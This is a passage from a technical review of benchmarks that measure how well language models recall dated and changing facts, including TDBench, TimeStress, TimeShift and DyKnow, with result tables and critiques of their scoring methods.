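*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* has more detailed closed-book results. Its test, TDBench, generates questions automatically from tables of dated facts. The questions cover 13 ways in which one period can relate to another, such as which president's term began before one date and ended between two others. The part based on Wikipedia has 6,177 questions about countries, athletes, organisations and the Olympics. To be marked correct, a model has to give both the right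 answer and the start or end dates that make it right. If a question has no right answer, the model has to say so.

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | No right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 34.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.4% | 20.6% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.4% | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.5% | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.6% | 10.9% | 28.9% |
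| GPT-3.5 | 38.7% | 12.4% | 56.8% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 6.7% | 20.9% |

Scores on questions with one right answer are much higher than on TempLAMA, even though the marking is stricter. The models are newer, but the choice of subjects probably matters too, because TDBench's developers picked subjects that most models are likely to have come across in training.

A date in the question can easily mislead a model when the question has no right answer. One such question asks which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. No term ended then, but a model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001, even though the prompt included a table of presidents and dates. GPT-3.5 may score high in this column only because it declines to answer more often.

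### How much does size help?

Larger models usually do better, but the gain is modest and other differences between models can outweigh it. On TempLAMA, RedPajama's right-name score rose from 7.0% with 3 billion parameters to 10.6% with 7 billion. But the four models with 7 billion parameters ranged from 6.5% to 15.1%, a wider spread than the gap between Alpaca and a model 25 times its size. On TDBench, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters did as well as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

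The cleanest comparison is between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The larger version scored 6.7 points higher on Park and colleagues' changed facts and 6.4 points higher on their unchanged ones. If size helped a model use the year, the gain should have been clearly larger on the changed facts. The similar gains suggest that the larger model simply remembers more.

Size may matter more when the question gives the time indirectly. TDBench includes 396 questions about the leaders of countries that hosted the Olympics. Some name the Games by year, as in "the 1988 Summer Olympics", and others by number, as in "the 24th Summer Olympics", so the model has to work out the year first. Granite 3.1 8B named the right leader for 73.7% of the questions that gave the year and 11.1% of those that gave the number. GPT-4o got 86.9% and 90.4%. But larger models can also have trouble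 with this, as GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 57.1%.

### Are older years worse than recent ones?

Accuracy is usually highest for years somewhat before the training cutoff and lower for earlier and later years. Wallat and colleagues found that scores on TempLAMA rose from 2010, peaked in 2015 or 2017, and then fell until 2020. On ArchivalQA, which ends in 2007, scores rose only slightly towards the most recent years.

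The training cutoff alone can't explain a fall in accuracy before 2020, because text-davinci-003 had training text up to mid-2021. Wallat and colleagues suggest a cause they call temporal inertia, in which documents that mention an older fact are plentiful, while those that mention a new one take years to accumulate. That fits the results of Fabre and colleagues, whose shuffled model did worst on the last year of its training text.

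Newer models show the same pattern over a longer period. On TDBench, accuracy across countries, athletes and organisations peaked for 2010 to 2015 and dropped noticeably for 2020 to 2025. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since Mixtral came out in December 2023 and its training data can't cover 2024. For countries alone, scores rose gradually from 1985 to 2010, with a jump between 1990 and 1995 in every model. The paper suggests that the training data may cover those years better. Alternatively, the questions from that period may be easier, because many involve newly independent countries with a single first president.

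Park and colleagues also found that models were most accurate on the middle years and less accurate on recent ones. The decline was clear when models had to write the answer, but in multiple-choice and true-or-false versions, accuracy on general facts seemed to rise over the years. The models might store the recent facts in their weights but have trouble retrieving them, as Calderon and colleagues found for facts that do not change.

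The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had a language model write the wrong options, and one sample prompt lists six teams that the French footballer Yann M'Vila played for and asks for three plausible teams not on the list. Unlike those in TiMoE, the wrong options are then clubs he never played for, so a model could pick his real club without knowing when he was there.

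### Which facts are hardest?

None of these tests ranks all nine of TempLAMA's relations, but heads of state and government seem to be the easiest. The eight models on TDBench named the right leader for 66.7% to 91.9% of the Olympic questions that gave the year. Giving the dates of a leader's term was harder. GPT-4 named the right leader 88.4% of the time but got both the name and the dates right only 67.2% of the time.

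Park and colleagues report that scores fluctuate most from year to year on two relations, positions held and sports teams, and they attribute this to how much these relations depend on time.

Indirect evidence suggests that questions about employers are harder still. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* started from TempLAMA's 34,962 test questions and kept only facts for which a model's answer changed correctly from one year to another. "Employer" has more questions than any other relation in TempLAMA, yet it left fewer usable cases than positions and sports teams. That may be because models rarely know when someone changed jobs. But the researchers also dropped years with several right answers, and people such as professors often have two employers at once, so this exclusion alone could explain the smaller number of cases.

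That study uses four models that are more recent than most of those above: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They scored best on TempLAMA among several open models of that size. The paper uses the scores only to choose models and does not report an overall accuracy.

### Is the wrong answer usually right for another year?

If models knew the facts but muddled the dates, most wrong answers would be outdated or premature ones. Wallat and colleagues used TempLAMA to check, since it gives the right answers for neighbouring years. They measured three kinds of error:

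- A shift is when the model names the object that came just before or just after the right one.
- Inertia is when the model fails to adopt a subject's most recent change.
- Invariance is when the model gives the same answer whatever the year.

| Model | Shift | Inertia | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 62.5% |
| Alpaca | 5.0% | 12.7% | 21.4% |
| RedPajama 7B | 3.9% | 9.2% | 66.9% |

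Shifts make up a small share of wrong answers. Text-davinci-003 failed to give the right name for more than three quarters of TempLAMA's questions, so most of its errors must have been something else, such as a name that was wrong for every year or a refusal to answer. When the researchers read 100 of Alpaca's wrong answers on ArchivalQA, nearly half were plausible, and only some of these had been right at another time. Text-davinci-003 more often declined to answer.

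RedPajama answered "Real Madrid" for Ronaldo in every year, as the year-blind baseline would, and it did something similar for about two thirds of subjects. Alpaca's much lower invariance figure doesn't mean that it used the year well, because a model that names a different club at random each year also scores low. Alpaca's answers contained the right name only 15.1% of the time. An answer of "Unknown" for all eleven years might also count as invariance, which could inflate the figure for text-davinci-003.

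One would expect stronger models to give a larger share of outdated answers, because a model has to know a person's earlier clubs before it can confuse them with the right one. There is some sign of this in questions about current facts. *When Facts Change* (Phan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that its twelve models often picked the current answer in multiple choice but wrote an outdated one in free response. Questions that state a past year may lead to different errors, though.

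### Does it help to reason first?

All the models in the tables above date from 2024 or earlier, and none were tested with the long internal reasoning that many models now do before they answer. The closest substitute in these studies is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes examples with written-out steps for the model to imitate.

On TDBench, this did little for single questions. The average over the eight models rose from 52.0% to 52.4% on questions with one right answer. Five models improved on these, Mixtral the most with a gain of 10.3 points, while GPT-3.5 and Granite each lost more than 11 points. On questions with several right answers, the average fell from 18.6% to 14.7%.

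Unlike the others, the Olympic questions take several steps to answer, and writing out those steps helped most models a great deal. GPT-4 rose from 67.2% to 92.4% and Granite from 50.5% to 70.2%, although GPT-3.5 fell from 63.1% to 39.4%. So reasoning seems to help models combine facts they can recall much more than it helps them recall those facts.

Park and colleagues tried a method more specific to dates. When a model was unsure about one year, they showed it its answers for the years just before and after, and asked it to check or revise its answer. In one example, a model placed the Ghanaian footballer Nana Akwasi Asare at FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012 but at FC Groningen in 2011. This kind of error is easy to fix from the neighbouring years. The share of general facts known in every year rose on average by 2.8 points for facts that stayed the same, but by only 0.4 for facts that changed.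 Neighbouring answers don't show in which year a change took place.

Models that reason by default may do better than this, since thinking helped GPT-5 and Gemini-3 recall the unchanging facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

Phan and Nguyen offer more recent evidence about dated facts, though from a single event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, so the right province for an old address depends on the date. They tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew of the reform. Fourteen of these rarely gave the new province when the question had no date, but adding a bare post-reform date raised the share of right answers to as high as 100%. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, they tested eight models with reasoning switched on and put "as of" and a date in front of the question. Seven of the eight never gave the old province alone.

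This is a much better result than any on TempLAMA, but the task is also easier. Each address has only two possible provinces, and all the addresses changed province on the same day, so a model that has learned about the reform only has to determine whether the stated date falls before or after it. For a footballer with five clubs, it would need a separate date for every move.

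## Can models tell a fact's right years from its wrong ones?

A model that correctly names Real Madrid as Ronaldo's club in 2012 may still not know when he joined or left. A tester can check this by keeping the fact fixed, changing only the date, and seeing whether the model gives the fact a higher probability for dates when it was true. The model doesn't have to write a name, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether "Liverpool" matches "Liverpool F.C."

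### TimeStress: the same question with many dates

Khodja, Bechet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, did this for 2,003 Wikidata facts with TimeStress, the Orange test mentioned earlier. Each statement in it consists of a date, a question and an answer, such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". With 1998 in place of 2011, the statement is false. For each date, the researchers compute the probability that the model gives to the answer after the date and the question. The model wins the comparison if

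$$p(o\mid s,r,\tau^+)>p(o\mid s,r,\tau^-)$$

where $\tau^+$ is a date on which the fact held and $\tau^-$ is one on which it did not.

A date can be a year, a month, or a day, and the two dates in a comparison always have the same level of precision. A date is correct if it falls entirely within the period when the fact held, incorrect if it falls entirely outside, and transitional if it falls partly within. Ronaldo joined Real Madrid in July 2009 and left in July 2018, so for the fact that he played there, 2012 is correct, 2005 is incorrect, and 2009 and 2018 are transitional. Transitional dates don't count towards the scores, which removes the changeover years that give TempLAMA's questions two right answers.

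Khodja and colleagues kept only facts that had start and end dates, lasted more than three years and ended before 2021, so that they were in the past for every model tested. They dropped any fact that held during two separate periods. Ronaldo's spell at Real Madrid meets these conditions, but his spell at Juventus doesn't, because it ended in 2021. They also required the subject and object to be popular, with a geometric average of at least 90,000 visits a month to their Wikipedia articles. The facts cover 86 relations, from sports teams and heads of government to marriages and the countries that cities have belonged to. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and a manual check of 50 found one error.

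For a fact that lasted $d$ years, the dates run from $5d$ years before the middle of that period to $5d$ years after it, but never beyond 2020. Ronaldo's nine years at Real Madrid, for example, would give a range from 1969 to 2020. The whole dataset has about 521,000 statements.

### Win rate and robustness

Khodja and colleagues report two measures. The win rate of a model on a fact is the share of comparisons that it wins. If $C$ is the set of correct dates and $I$ the set of incorrect ones, then at a single granularity it is

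$$W=\frac{1}{|C|\,|I|}\sum_{\tau^+\in C}\;\sum_{\tau^-\in I}\mathbf{1}\bigl[p(o\mid s,r,\tau^+)>p(o\mid s,r,\tau^-)\bigr]$$

Robustness is 1 if the model wins every comparison for a fact and 0 otherwise. The average over all facts is the share of facts for which the model wins every comparison.

They tested nine open models from 2024 or earlier, with between 450 million and 70 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning (further training on sample requests and responses to turn a text predictor into an assistant). The five most robust of these 18 models were all instruction-tuned, and their average win rates ranged from 78% to 87%. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest. Even the smallest models did better than the 50% expected from chance.

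Robustness was far lower. The best model, the tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, made no errors on about 17% of the facts when the dates were years, and on 11% when months and days counted as well. Most of the others reached no more than 3%.

#### What a high win rate requires

One clear advantage of the win rate over a TempLAMA score is that a model that ignores the date does no better than chance.

A model can get a high win rate with only a rough sense of the era, though. For Ronaldo at Real Madrid, with whole years as dates, the correct years are the eight from 2010 to 2017, and the incorrect ones are the 40 from 1969 to 2008, plus 2019 and 2020. Ronaldo first played for a senior team in 2002, so 33 of the 42 incorrect years fall before his career. A model that knew when his career began but had no idea when he was at Real Madrid would prefer a correct year to those 33 every time and to the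 other nine about half the time, for a win rate of about 89%. That is higher than the average of any model tested. Other facts have different ranges, but an average of 87% doesn't mean that a model knows the dates of 87% of the facts.

This may also explain why Khodja and colleagues found higher win rates for facts that lasted longer. They saw no reason why a fact that lasted 30 years should be easier to place in time than one that lasted three. However, the longer a fact lasted, the wider its range of dates. A four-year fact has dates up to 20 years from its midpoint, while a 40-year fact has dates up to 200 years from it, and dates that far away are much easier to rule out.

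#### Probability inside and outside the validity period

Averaged over all the facts and models, the probability of the answer was highest for dates inside the validity period and fell gradually for dates further before or after it. Models therefore encode some information about when these facts held. The answer also had a clearly higher probability in transitional years than in incorrect ones. Khodja and colleagues suggest that the training text mentions a fact most often in the years when it begins and ends, such as the first and last years of a president's term.

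The comparisons are only relative, however, so a model can win all of them and still give the right answer a low probability on every date, in which case it would answer with some other name. The test also doesn't show which name the model favors once the fact no longer holds. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses that gap by collecting the complete list of recorded holders for each fact from Wikidata and matching the model's answer against all of them. If A, B and C have held a post, and C is the right answer, the method can identify a wrong answer as A or B instead of just marking it wrong.

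### How strict is a perfect record?

Robustness errs in the other direction, because a model fails on a fact if it loses a single comparison. Khodja and colleagues report an average of 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates per fact. These averages must be for one granularity, since 521,000 statements for 2,003 facts is about 260 per fact, or three times the 85 dates. A model must therefore win about 11 × 74 = 814 comparisons per fact to be perfect on years alone.

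If a model won each comparison with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect record on a fact would be

$$0.99^{814}\approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. Even with a probability of 0.999, it would have a perfect record on only 44% of the facts.

The comparisons aren't independent, though, because all 814 come from just 85 probabilities, one for each date. A perfect record means only that the least likely correct date still beats the most likely incorrect one:

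$$\min_{\tau^+\in C}p(o\mid s,r,\tau^+)>\max_{\tau^-\in I}p(o\mid s,r,\tau^-)$$

If the model gives the answer an unusually high probability for one incorrect year, that year may beat all 11 correct years at once, and an incorrect year with a very low probability loses to all of them. Wins and losses therefore come in groups, which makes perfect records more common than they would be if the comparisons were independent. For a model that ranked the years at random, treating the 814 comparisons as independent coin flips would give a chance of about 1 in 10²⁴⁵. The actual chance that the 11 correct years would take the top 11 of the 85 places is about 1 in 21 trillion. That is still negligible, so a perfect record is good evidence that a model knows roughly when a fact held.

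A failure is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know when a fact held. Ronaldo's eight correct and 42 incorrect years give 336 comparisons. If a model's only mistake is to find Real Madrid slightly more likely for 2019 than for 2010, it gets 335 of them right, so its win rate is 99.7% but its robustness on the fact is 0. The 11% for Gemma 2 27B is therefore probably well below the share of facts it can date to within a year or so.

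### Errors far from the validity period

Khodja and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond small slips at the edges. They measured how far each date lies from the fact's validity period, as the distance between their midpoints divided by the length of the validity period:

$$|\alpha|=\frac{|\,\text{midpoint of date}-\text{midpoint of validity period}\,|}{\text{length of validity period}}$$

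Any date with $|\alpha|$ above ½ is incorrect. The researchers then looked only at facts a model seemed to know, meaning those on which it won at least 95% of the comparisons. The table shows what share of the incorrect dates that beat a correct one were far from the correct years, and it illustrates the distances with Ronaldo's years at Real Madrid.

| Distance | For Ronaldo at Real Madrid | Statements as plain text | Statements in chat form |
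|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert\alpha\rvert\ge 1$ | 2004 or earlier | 19% | 25% |
| $\lvert\alpha\rvert\ge 2$ | 1995 or earlier | 9% | 13% |
| $\lvert\alpha\rvert\ge 3$ | 1986 or earlier | 6% | 8% |
| $\lvert\alpha\rvert\ge 4$ | 1977 or earlier | 4% | 5% |

Ronaldo was born in 1985, so the last two rows cover errors where a model prefers a date when he was a baby or not yet born. Khodja and colleagues call such errors rare but critical, and say that a person who knew the fact's dates would not make them. The models still made some of these errors on facts where they got 99% of the comparisons right.

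Most errors were still close to the validity period. In the Ronaldo example, 36 of the 42 incorrect years (86%) are at a distance of 1 or more. If errors were equally likely in every incorrect year, about 86% of them would be that far away, but only 19% were.

Some of the distant errors may not reflect a mistaken belief about dates. One TimeStress statement reads "On June 17, 1989, which basketball team did Jimmy Butler belong to? Chicago Bulls". Butler was born that September, so the question has no right answer. The model still has to assign probability to possible continuations, and a team strongly associated with Butler is an obvious one. A person would reject the question, but the test only measures the probability the model gives "Chicago Bulls", so it can't credit a refusal.

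### From year to month to day

If Obama was not president in 1998, he was not president in November 1998 or on 15 November 1998. So a model that places a fact correctly by year should also place it correctly by month and day. TimeStress tests this by adding a random month to each year, and then a random day to each month. It discards the finer dates that fall in a transitional year, so the number of comparisons stays the same.

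Khodja and colleagues count a fact as known at one granularity if the model has a perfect record there. For the five most robust models, they then calculated how often a fact known at one granularity was also known at another:

| Known by | Also known by year | Also known by month | Also known by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | – | 68% | 58% |
| Month | 78% | – | 71% |
| Day | 77% | 83% | – |

On average, the models failed to carry a fact over in 28% of cases, most often from a year to a more precise date. Telling the models in the prompt that a fact valid for a year is valid on every date in that year barely helped. The two explanations the researchers tried raised the average success rate from 73% to 76% for statements in plain text and made no substantial difference for statements in chat form.

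These percentages are based on robustness, which is a strict measure. For a fact that is robust for years to stay robust for months, a model has to win another 800 or so comparisons without a single loss. If it won the first 800 partly by luck, it would probably lose at least one of the next 800 even if it applied its knowledge consistently. A further, date-by-date analysis by Khodja and colleagues supports this reading. The results for years, months and days differed mainly near the edges of the validity period, where the model may not know when the fact began or ended. Further from the edges, the results were nearly the same at every granularity, but never identical.

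### Which facts do models place best?

Models did better on more popular facts, and since TimeStress includes only popular ones, Khodja and colleagues regard the models' scores as a probable upper limit for facts in general. Models also did better when Wikidata listed more alternative objects for the same subject and relation, such as more clubs for the same player. This is surprising, because more clubs offer more chances for confusion. Popularity may explain it, since Wikidata's editors probably record more about famous people.

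The models did worse on facts from further in the past. This fits the pattern on TempLAMA, where accuracy was highest for years somewhat before the training cutoff. TimeStress goes back to about 1800 and includes only facts that stopped being true before 2021, so it leaves out the most recent years, on which models also do badly.

Different models also had perfect records on different facts. For 384 facts, at least one of the five most robust models had a perfect record, but all five did for only 34 of them. If robustness depended mostly on how well the training text covers a fact, the overlap would probably be larger. The small overlap suggests that chance decides many borderline cases.

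### TimeShift: when did this happen?

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) also varies the date, but it tests news events instead of facts that hold for a period. Its dataset has more than 8,000 headlines from 2018 to 2024, each with an exact day. The TimeShift method puts different dates in front of a headline, as in "It is 5 July, 2023. Meta launches Threads", where the date is correct. It takes the date that gives the whole text the highest probability as the model's answer. The model has to recall the date of a known event, which is closer to recalling the year of a fact than to naming Ronaldo's club in a given year.

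Scoring every day of seven years would take more than 2,500 runs for each headline, so TimeShift searches in steps:

1. It compares the years and picks the most likely one. If the year is wrong, the search stops.
2. It compares the twelve months of that year. If the month is wrong, the search stops.
3. It compares the days of that month.

Of the 22 models tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, Gemma 2 27B without instruction tuning did best. The last column shows what a random guess would score if the search covers the dataset's seven years.

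| Step | Gemma 2 27B | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 55.2% | 14.3% |
| Month, when the year was right | 42.1% | 8.3% |
| Day, when the year and month were right | 9.0% | about 3.3% |
| Exact date | 2.1% | 0.04% |

To get the exact date, the model must get all three steps right. It did so for only about one headline in 48, which is still some 50 times better than guessing. The year accuracy is harder to interpret, because a headline can name a president or a product, which lets a model narrow down the year even if it has never come across the event.

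Larger models generally did better, but the training text also mattered. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained heavily on synthetic text, got the year right for 34.3% of the headlines, while Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, got 33.4%. Herel and colleagues suggest that synthetic text lacks the ties to real-world dates needed for this kind of recall.

Accuracy fell for recent events, as it did on TempLAMA. Most of these models had training cutoffs around the end of 2023, so their training data could not include the 2024 headlines, which make up about a seventh of the set.

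#### The same event in other words

Herel and colleagues reword each headline four ways to measure stability, which they define as the probability that a model gets the date right for a reworded headline, given that it got the original right. Stability for the year ranged from 11.1%, for a tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to 39.4%, for Gemma 2 27B.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the definition. Picking one of seven years at random would be right 14.3% of the time, so a stability of 11.1% would mean that a small model does worse than guessing on events it had already dated correctly. The figures for the day go down to 0.02%, far below the 3% that guessing would give. Perhaps the year figures are shares of all events, not only of those the model dated correctly. In that case, Gemma 2 27B would have kept the right year for about 71% of the events it had dated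 correctly (39.4 out of 55.2). The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the percentages, and it shows that larger models are more stable under new wording.

Year accuracy also depended on the date format. In a trial on a tenth of the headlines with three small models, it was 31.5% with "It is 5 July, 2023." and 26.7% with "2023-7-5:". Herel and colleagues used the format that worked best, so their scores depend on the wording, as do scores from a single LAMA template.

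### The probability of an answer and the probability of a date

TimeStress and TimeShift both compare probabilities, but not the same ones. TimeStress measures the probability of the answer after the date, so how likely the model finds the date itself plays no part. TimeShift measures the probability of the whole text, including the date. For an event $e$ and a date $\tau$, this splits into two parts:

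$$\log p(\tau,e)=\log p(\tau)+\log p(e\mid\tau)$$

The first part measures the model's prior for the date, which is the probability the model assigns to "It is 5 July, 2023." before it processes the headline. The second part measures how well the headline fits that date, and only this part depends on what the model knows about the event.

The prior can make TimeShift pick the wrong year. Suppose that a model gives 2021 a prior of 20% and 2023 a prior of 5%, and that it assigns the headline about Threads three times as much probability after 2023 as after 2021. The headline alone favors 2023, the right year, but the scores are proportional to 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 for 2021 and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for 2023, so TimeShift picks 2021.

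Including a prior can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, $p(\tau,e)$ for a given headline is proportional to $p(\tau\mid e)$, the model's probability for the date given that headline. If some years had more events in the test, favouring them would help. But Herel and colleagues spread their headlines evenly over the years, so a model that strongly favours some years is at a disadvantage.

The prior may also account for some of the fall in accuracy on recent events. Herel and colleagues attribute it to the smaller amount of training text about those events. But text that gives 2023 or 2024 as the present date is also scarce in the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023. Such a model would assign those dates low probability, so it could score lower on recent headlines even when it has learned about the events.

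Both methods need access to the model's probabilities. Herel and colleagues note that this ruled out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. The models they tested, like those in TimeStress, are open and date from 2024 or earlier, so neither set of scores shows how well the strongest models of 2026 place facts in time.

### Does instruction tuning help or hurt?

The two tests disagree about instruction tuning. In TimeStress, the tuned version of a model was mostly more robust than the original, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was 3.6 times as robust. In TimeShift, the tuned version did worse in every family of models. These are the shares of headlines for which each version picked the right year:

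| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.2% | 44.1% | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5% | 46.9% | −1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.5% | 46.4% | −2.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% | 40.1% | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9% | 32.8% | −8.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 29.7% | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 25.9% | −7.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 29.9% | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23.5% | 22.1% | −1.4 |

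Several models appear in both tests, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. The tuned Gemma 2 27B was the most robust of the 18 models in TimeStress, but in TimeShift it lost more from tuning than any other model.

Herel and colleagues suspect that tuning makes models more flexible but weakens their memory for dates. If that were the main reason, tuning should have hurt Gemma 2 27B on TimeStress too. It seems more likely that the tuned models still have the dates and that TimeShift elicits them less well than TimeStress does.

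This could happen in two ways. First, tuning changes how a model predicts ordinary text. TimeShift adds up the probabilities of a date and a headline of up to 30 words, so these changes could easily blur the small differences between years. TimeStress measures only the answer, which is usually a short name. Second, tuning could shift the model's prior for dates, which affects only TimeShift.

The kind of text may matter too. TimeStress uses questions and answers, which resemble the examples used in tuning, while "It is 5 July, 2023." followed by a headline looks more like a news page. But this can't be the full explanation, because average robustness fell when Khodja and colleagues put their statements into the chat format used in tuning. The effect varied a lot between models, and the drop was most noticeable for the Gemma 2 models.

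The TimeStress evidence has a weakness too, because most models had a perfect record on very few facts. One percentage point of robustness is only 20 facts, so a large ratio between two versions can come from a few dozen facts, and a single comparison may decide whether each one counts. The tests also measure different things, so a model could get better at placing a president's eight years in office while getting worse at dating a single news story.

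A tester could check the role of the prior by subtracting $\log p(\tau)$ from each TimeShift score and ranking the years again by $\log p(e\mid\tau)$ alone. If the gap between the two versions of Gemma 2 27B then shrank, much of the apparent loss would come from the model giving certain dates a higher probability regardless of the headline. If the gap stayed the same, the tuned model would be worse at matching the headline to its year.

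## Which year does a model answer for when the question names none or the fact has since changed?

People usually leave the year out of a question. Someone who asks which club Ronaldo plays for wants his current club, but a model has learned about several of his clubs and must give one. Its answer can be outdated because it learned the current fact but still gave an older one, or because the fact changed after its training cutoff. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the current answer, every earlier answer, and each model's training cutoff.

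### Llama 2 and the year 2019

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, asked models questions that named no year and checked which year the answers matched. This is a different group from the one that made LAMA-TK. The models all date from early 2024 or before, so the scores are out of date, but later studies have continued to find the same problem.

The researchers started from Wikipedia tables with a column for the year, and GPT-4 wrote questions whose answers were in the other columns. They kept 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023 and an average of 15.6, so a typical answer lasted only a year or two. They then used token-level F1 to compare each model's answers with the right answers for each year from 2000 to 2023. The year with the highest score is the one the model's answers fit best.

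Meta's Llama 2 70B had training text up to September 2022, but its answers fit 2019 best. Its F1 was 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 against whichever year's answer matched best, so the model often named something that had been right at some point. The 55.9 is probably too high, because with about 15 right answers per question, a wrong name has many chances to share a word with one of them.

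Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training text contains too little about the most recent years. Wallat and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, temporal inertia, for TempLAMA.

### Moving the default to another year

The same group tried three ways of getting Llama 2 to answer for 2022:

- **Prompting.** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and put five worked examples in front of it, with answers that were right for 2022.
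- **Fine-tuning to a year.** They trained the model further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no dates at all. To avoid teaching it new facts, they chose questions where at least one of ten sampled answers came close to the right one.
- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each training question, they looked for the latest year whose answer the model seemed to know, and trained it to name that year before answering.

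| Llama 2 70B | F1 against 2022 | F1 against 2021 | F1 against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompted to 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62%, and prompting did almost as well. The last column hardly moved, as one would expect if the methods mostly changed which of its answers the model gave and taught it few new ones. Two control experiments support this reading. Training on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model towards the present, so practice with the question format can't explain the gain. Training on Natural Questions, an older general question set, moved it towards 2017, perhaps because the set dates from about then. The training and test questions also came from different Wikipedia pages.

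Fine-tuning can also move the default year backwards. After fine-tuning to 2010, the model scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the unchanged model did. Of all the target years, 2019 gave the best results, and it was also the year Llama 2 already favoured. No method got the model to answer most of the 2022 questions correctly.

### Checking answers against the current Wikidata

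An answer key that stops at 2023 soon becomes outdated. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) checks 24 models against Wikidata, which editors keep up to date. It classifies each answer as correct, outdated or incorrect, and reports outdated knowledge as one of its main findings. It also tests four methods of editing outdated facts in a model.

DyKnow's marking seems to put many answers in the wrong category. For *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering*, five graduate students checked 1,000 answers from eight models by hand. They agreed with only 67% of DyKnow's "correct" labels and 69% of its "outdated" labels. When the models also had to date their answers, as in the paper's own test, agreement rose to 98% for "correct" and 95% for "outdated".

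The share of outdated answers also depends on how often a model declines to answer. *FreshLLMs* (2023) found that GPT-4 refused 60% of questions about fast-changing facts, while ChatGPT refused 16%. GPT-4 never got more than 15% right on questions about fast-changing or recent facts, but a refusal doesn't mislead the user as an outdated answer does.

Two later projects deal with ageing answer keys. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) picks out the time-sensitive questions in existing tests, retrieves current answers from the web, and compares them with the old key and the models' answers. *EvoWiki* (2025) rebuilds its questions automatically and sorts facts as stable, evolved or uncharted. The models tested on it often gave outdated or wrong answers about evolved facts.

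### The current answer in multiple choice, an older one in free text

A model may pick the current answer from a list but write an older one when it has no list to choose from. *When Facts Change* tested this with update notices from the cloud-computing services AWS and Azure, and with World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. A typical question is how much data a certain AWS storage device can hold, which changed over the years. The answer key for each of the twelve models used only documents from before that model's cutoff, so the model could in principle have learned the current answer.

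The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4, chose the current answer in 53–76% of the multiple-choice questions but wrote it in only 12–51% of the free-text ones. Between 23% and 54% of the free-text answers were outdated. When a free-text answer was outdated, the model picked the current answer in the multiple-choice version of the same question in 45% of cases for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the outbreak reports.

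They conclude that the models have the current fact and fail to recall it. The evidence supports that for some questions, but there are two reasons to discount the numbers. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so a share of 32% leaves little room for hidden knowledge. Also, multiple choice is easier for facts that never changed. These are GPT-5-mini's scores on AWS:

| | Free text | Multiple choice | Difference |
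|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | 29.6% | 60.0% | 30.4 |
| Facts that stayed the same | 55.4% | 82.1% | 26.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 36 points higher in multiple choice than in free text in both rows, so most of the gain from multiple choice has nothing to do with time. Scores are lower in both formats when the fact has changed. For GPT-5-mini, the drop is 26 points in free text and 22 in multiple choice.

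The question writers used formerly correct answers as wrong options in the multiple-choice questions wherever they had enough of them, as in *TiMoE*. GPT-4.1-mini's multiple-choice score dropped by about 15% on AWS and on the outbreak reports when a new fact had replaced an old one and the old one was among the options.

#### Comparing the older and the newer name directly

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* compares probabilities instead of using either format. For each change of office holder, it measures the probability a model gives to the older and newer names after a plain question ("Who is the ...?") and after a dated one ("As of ..., who was the ...?"). It counts a conflict when the older name is more likely after the plain question and the newer name is more likely after the dated one. The newer name must also have an average log probability of at least −3 per token after the dated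 question, or about 5% per token. Below that threshold, the paper treats the newer fact as missing from the model.

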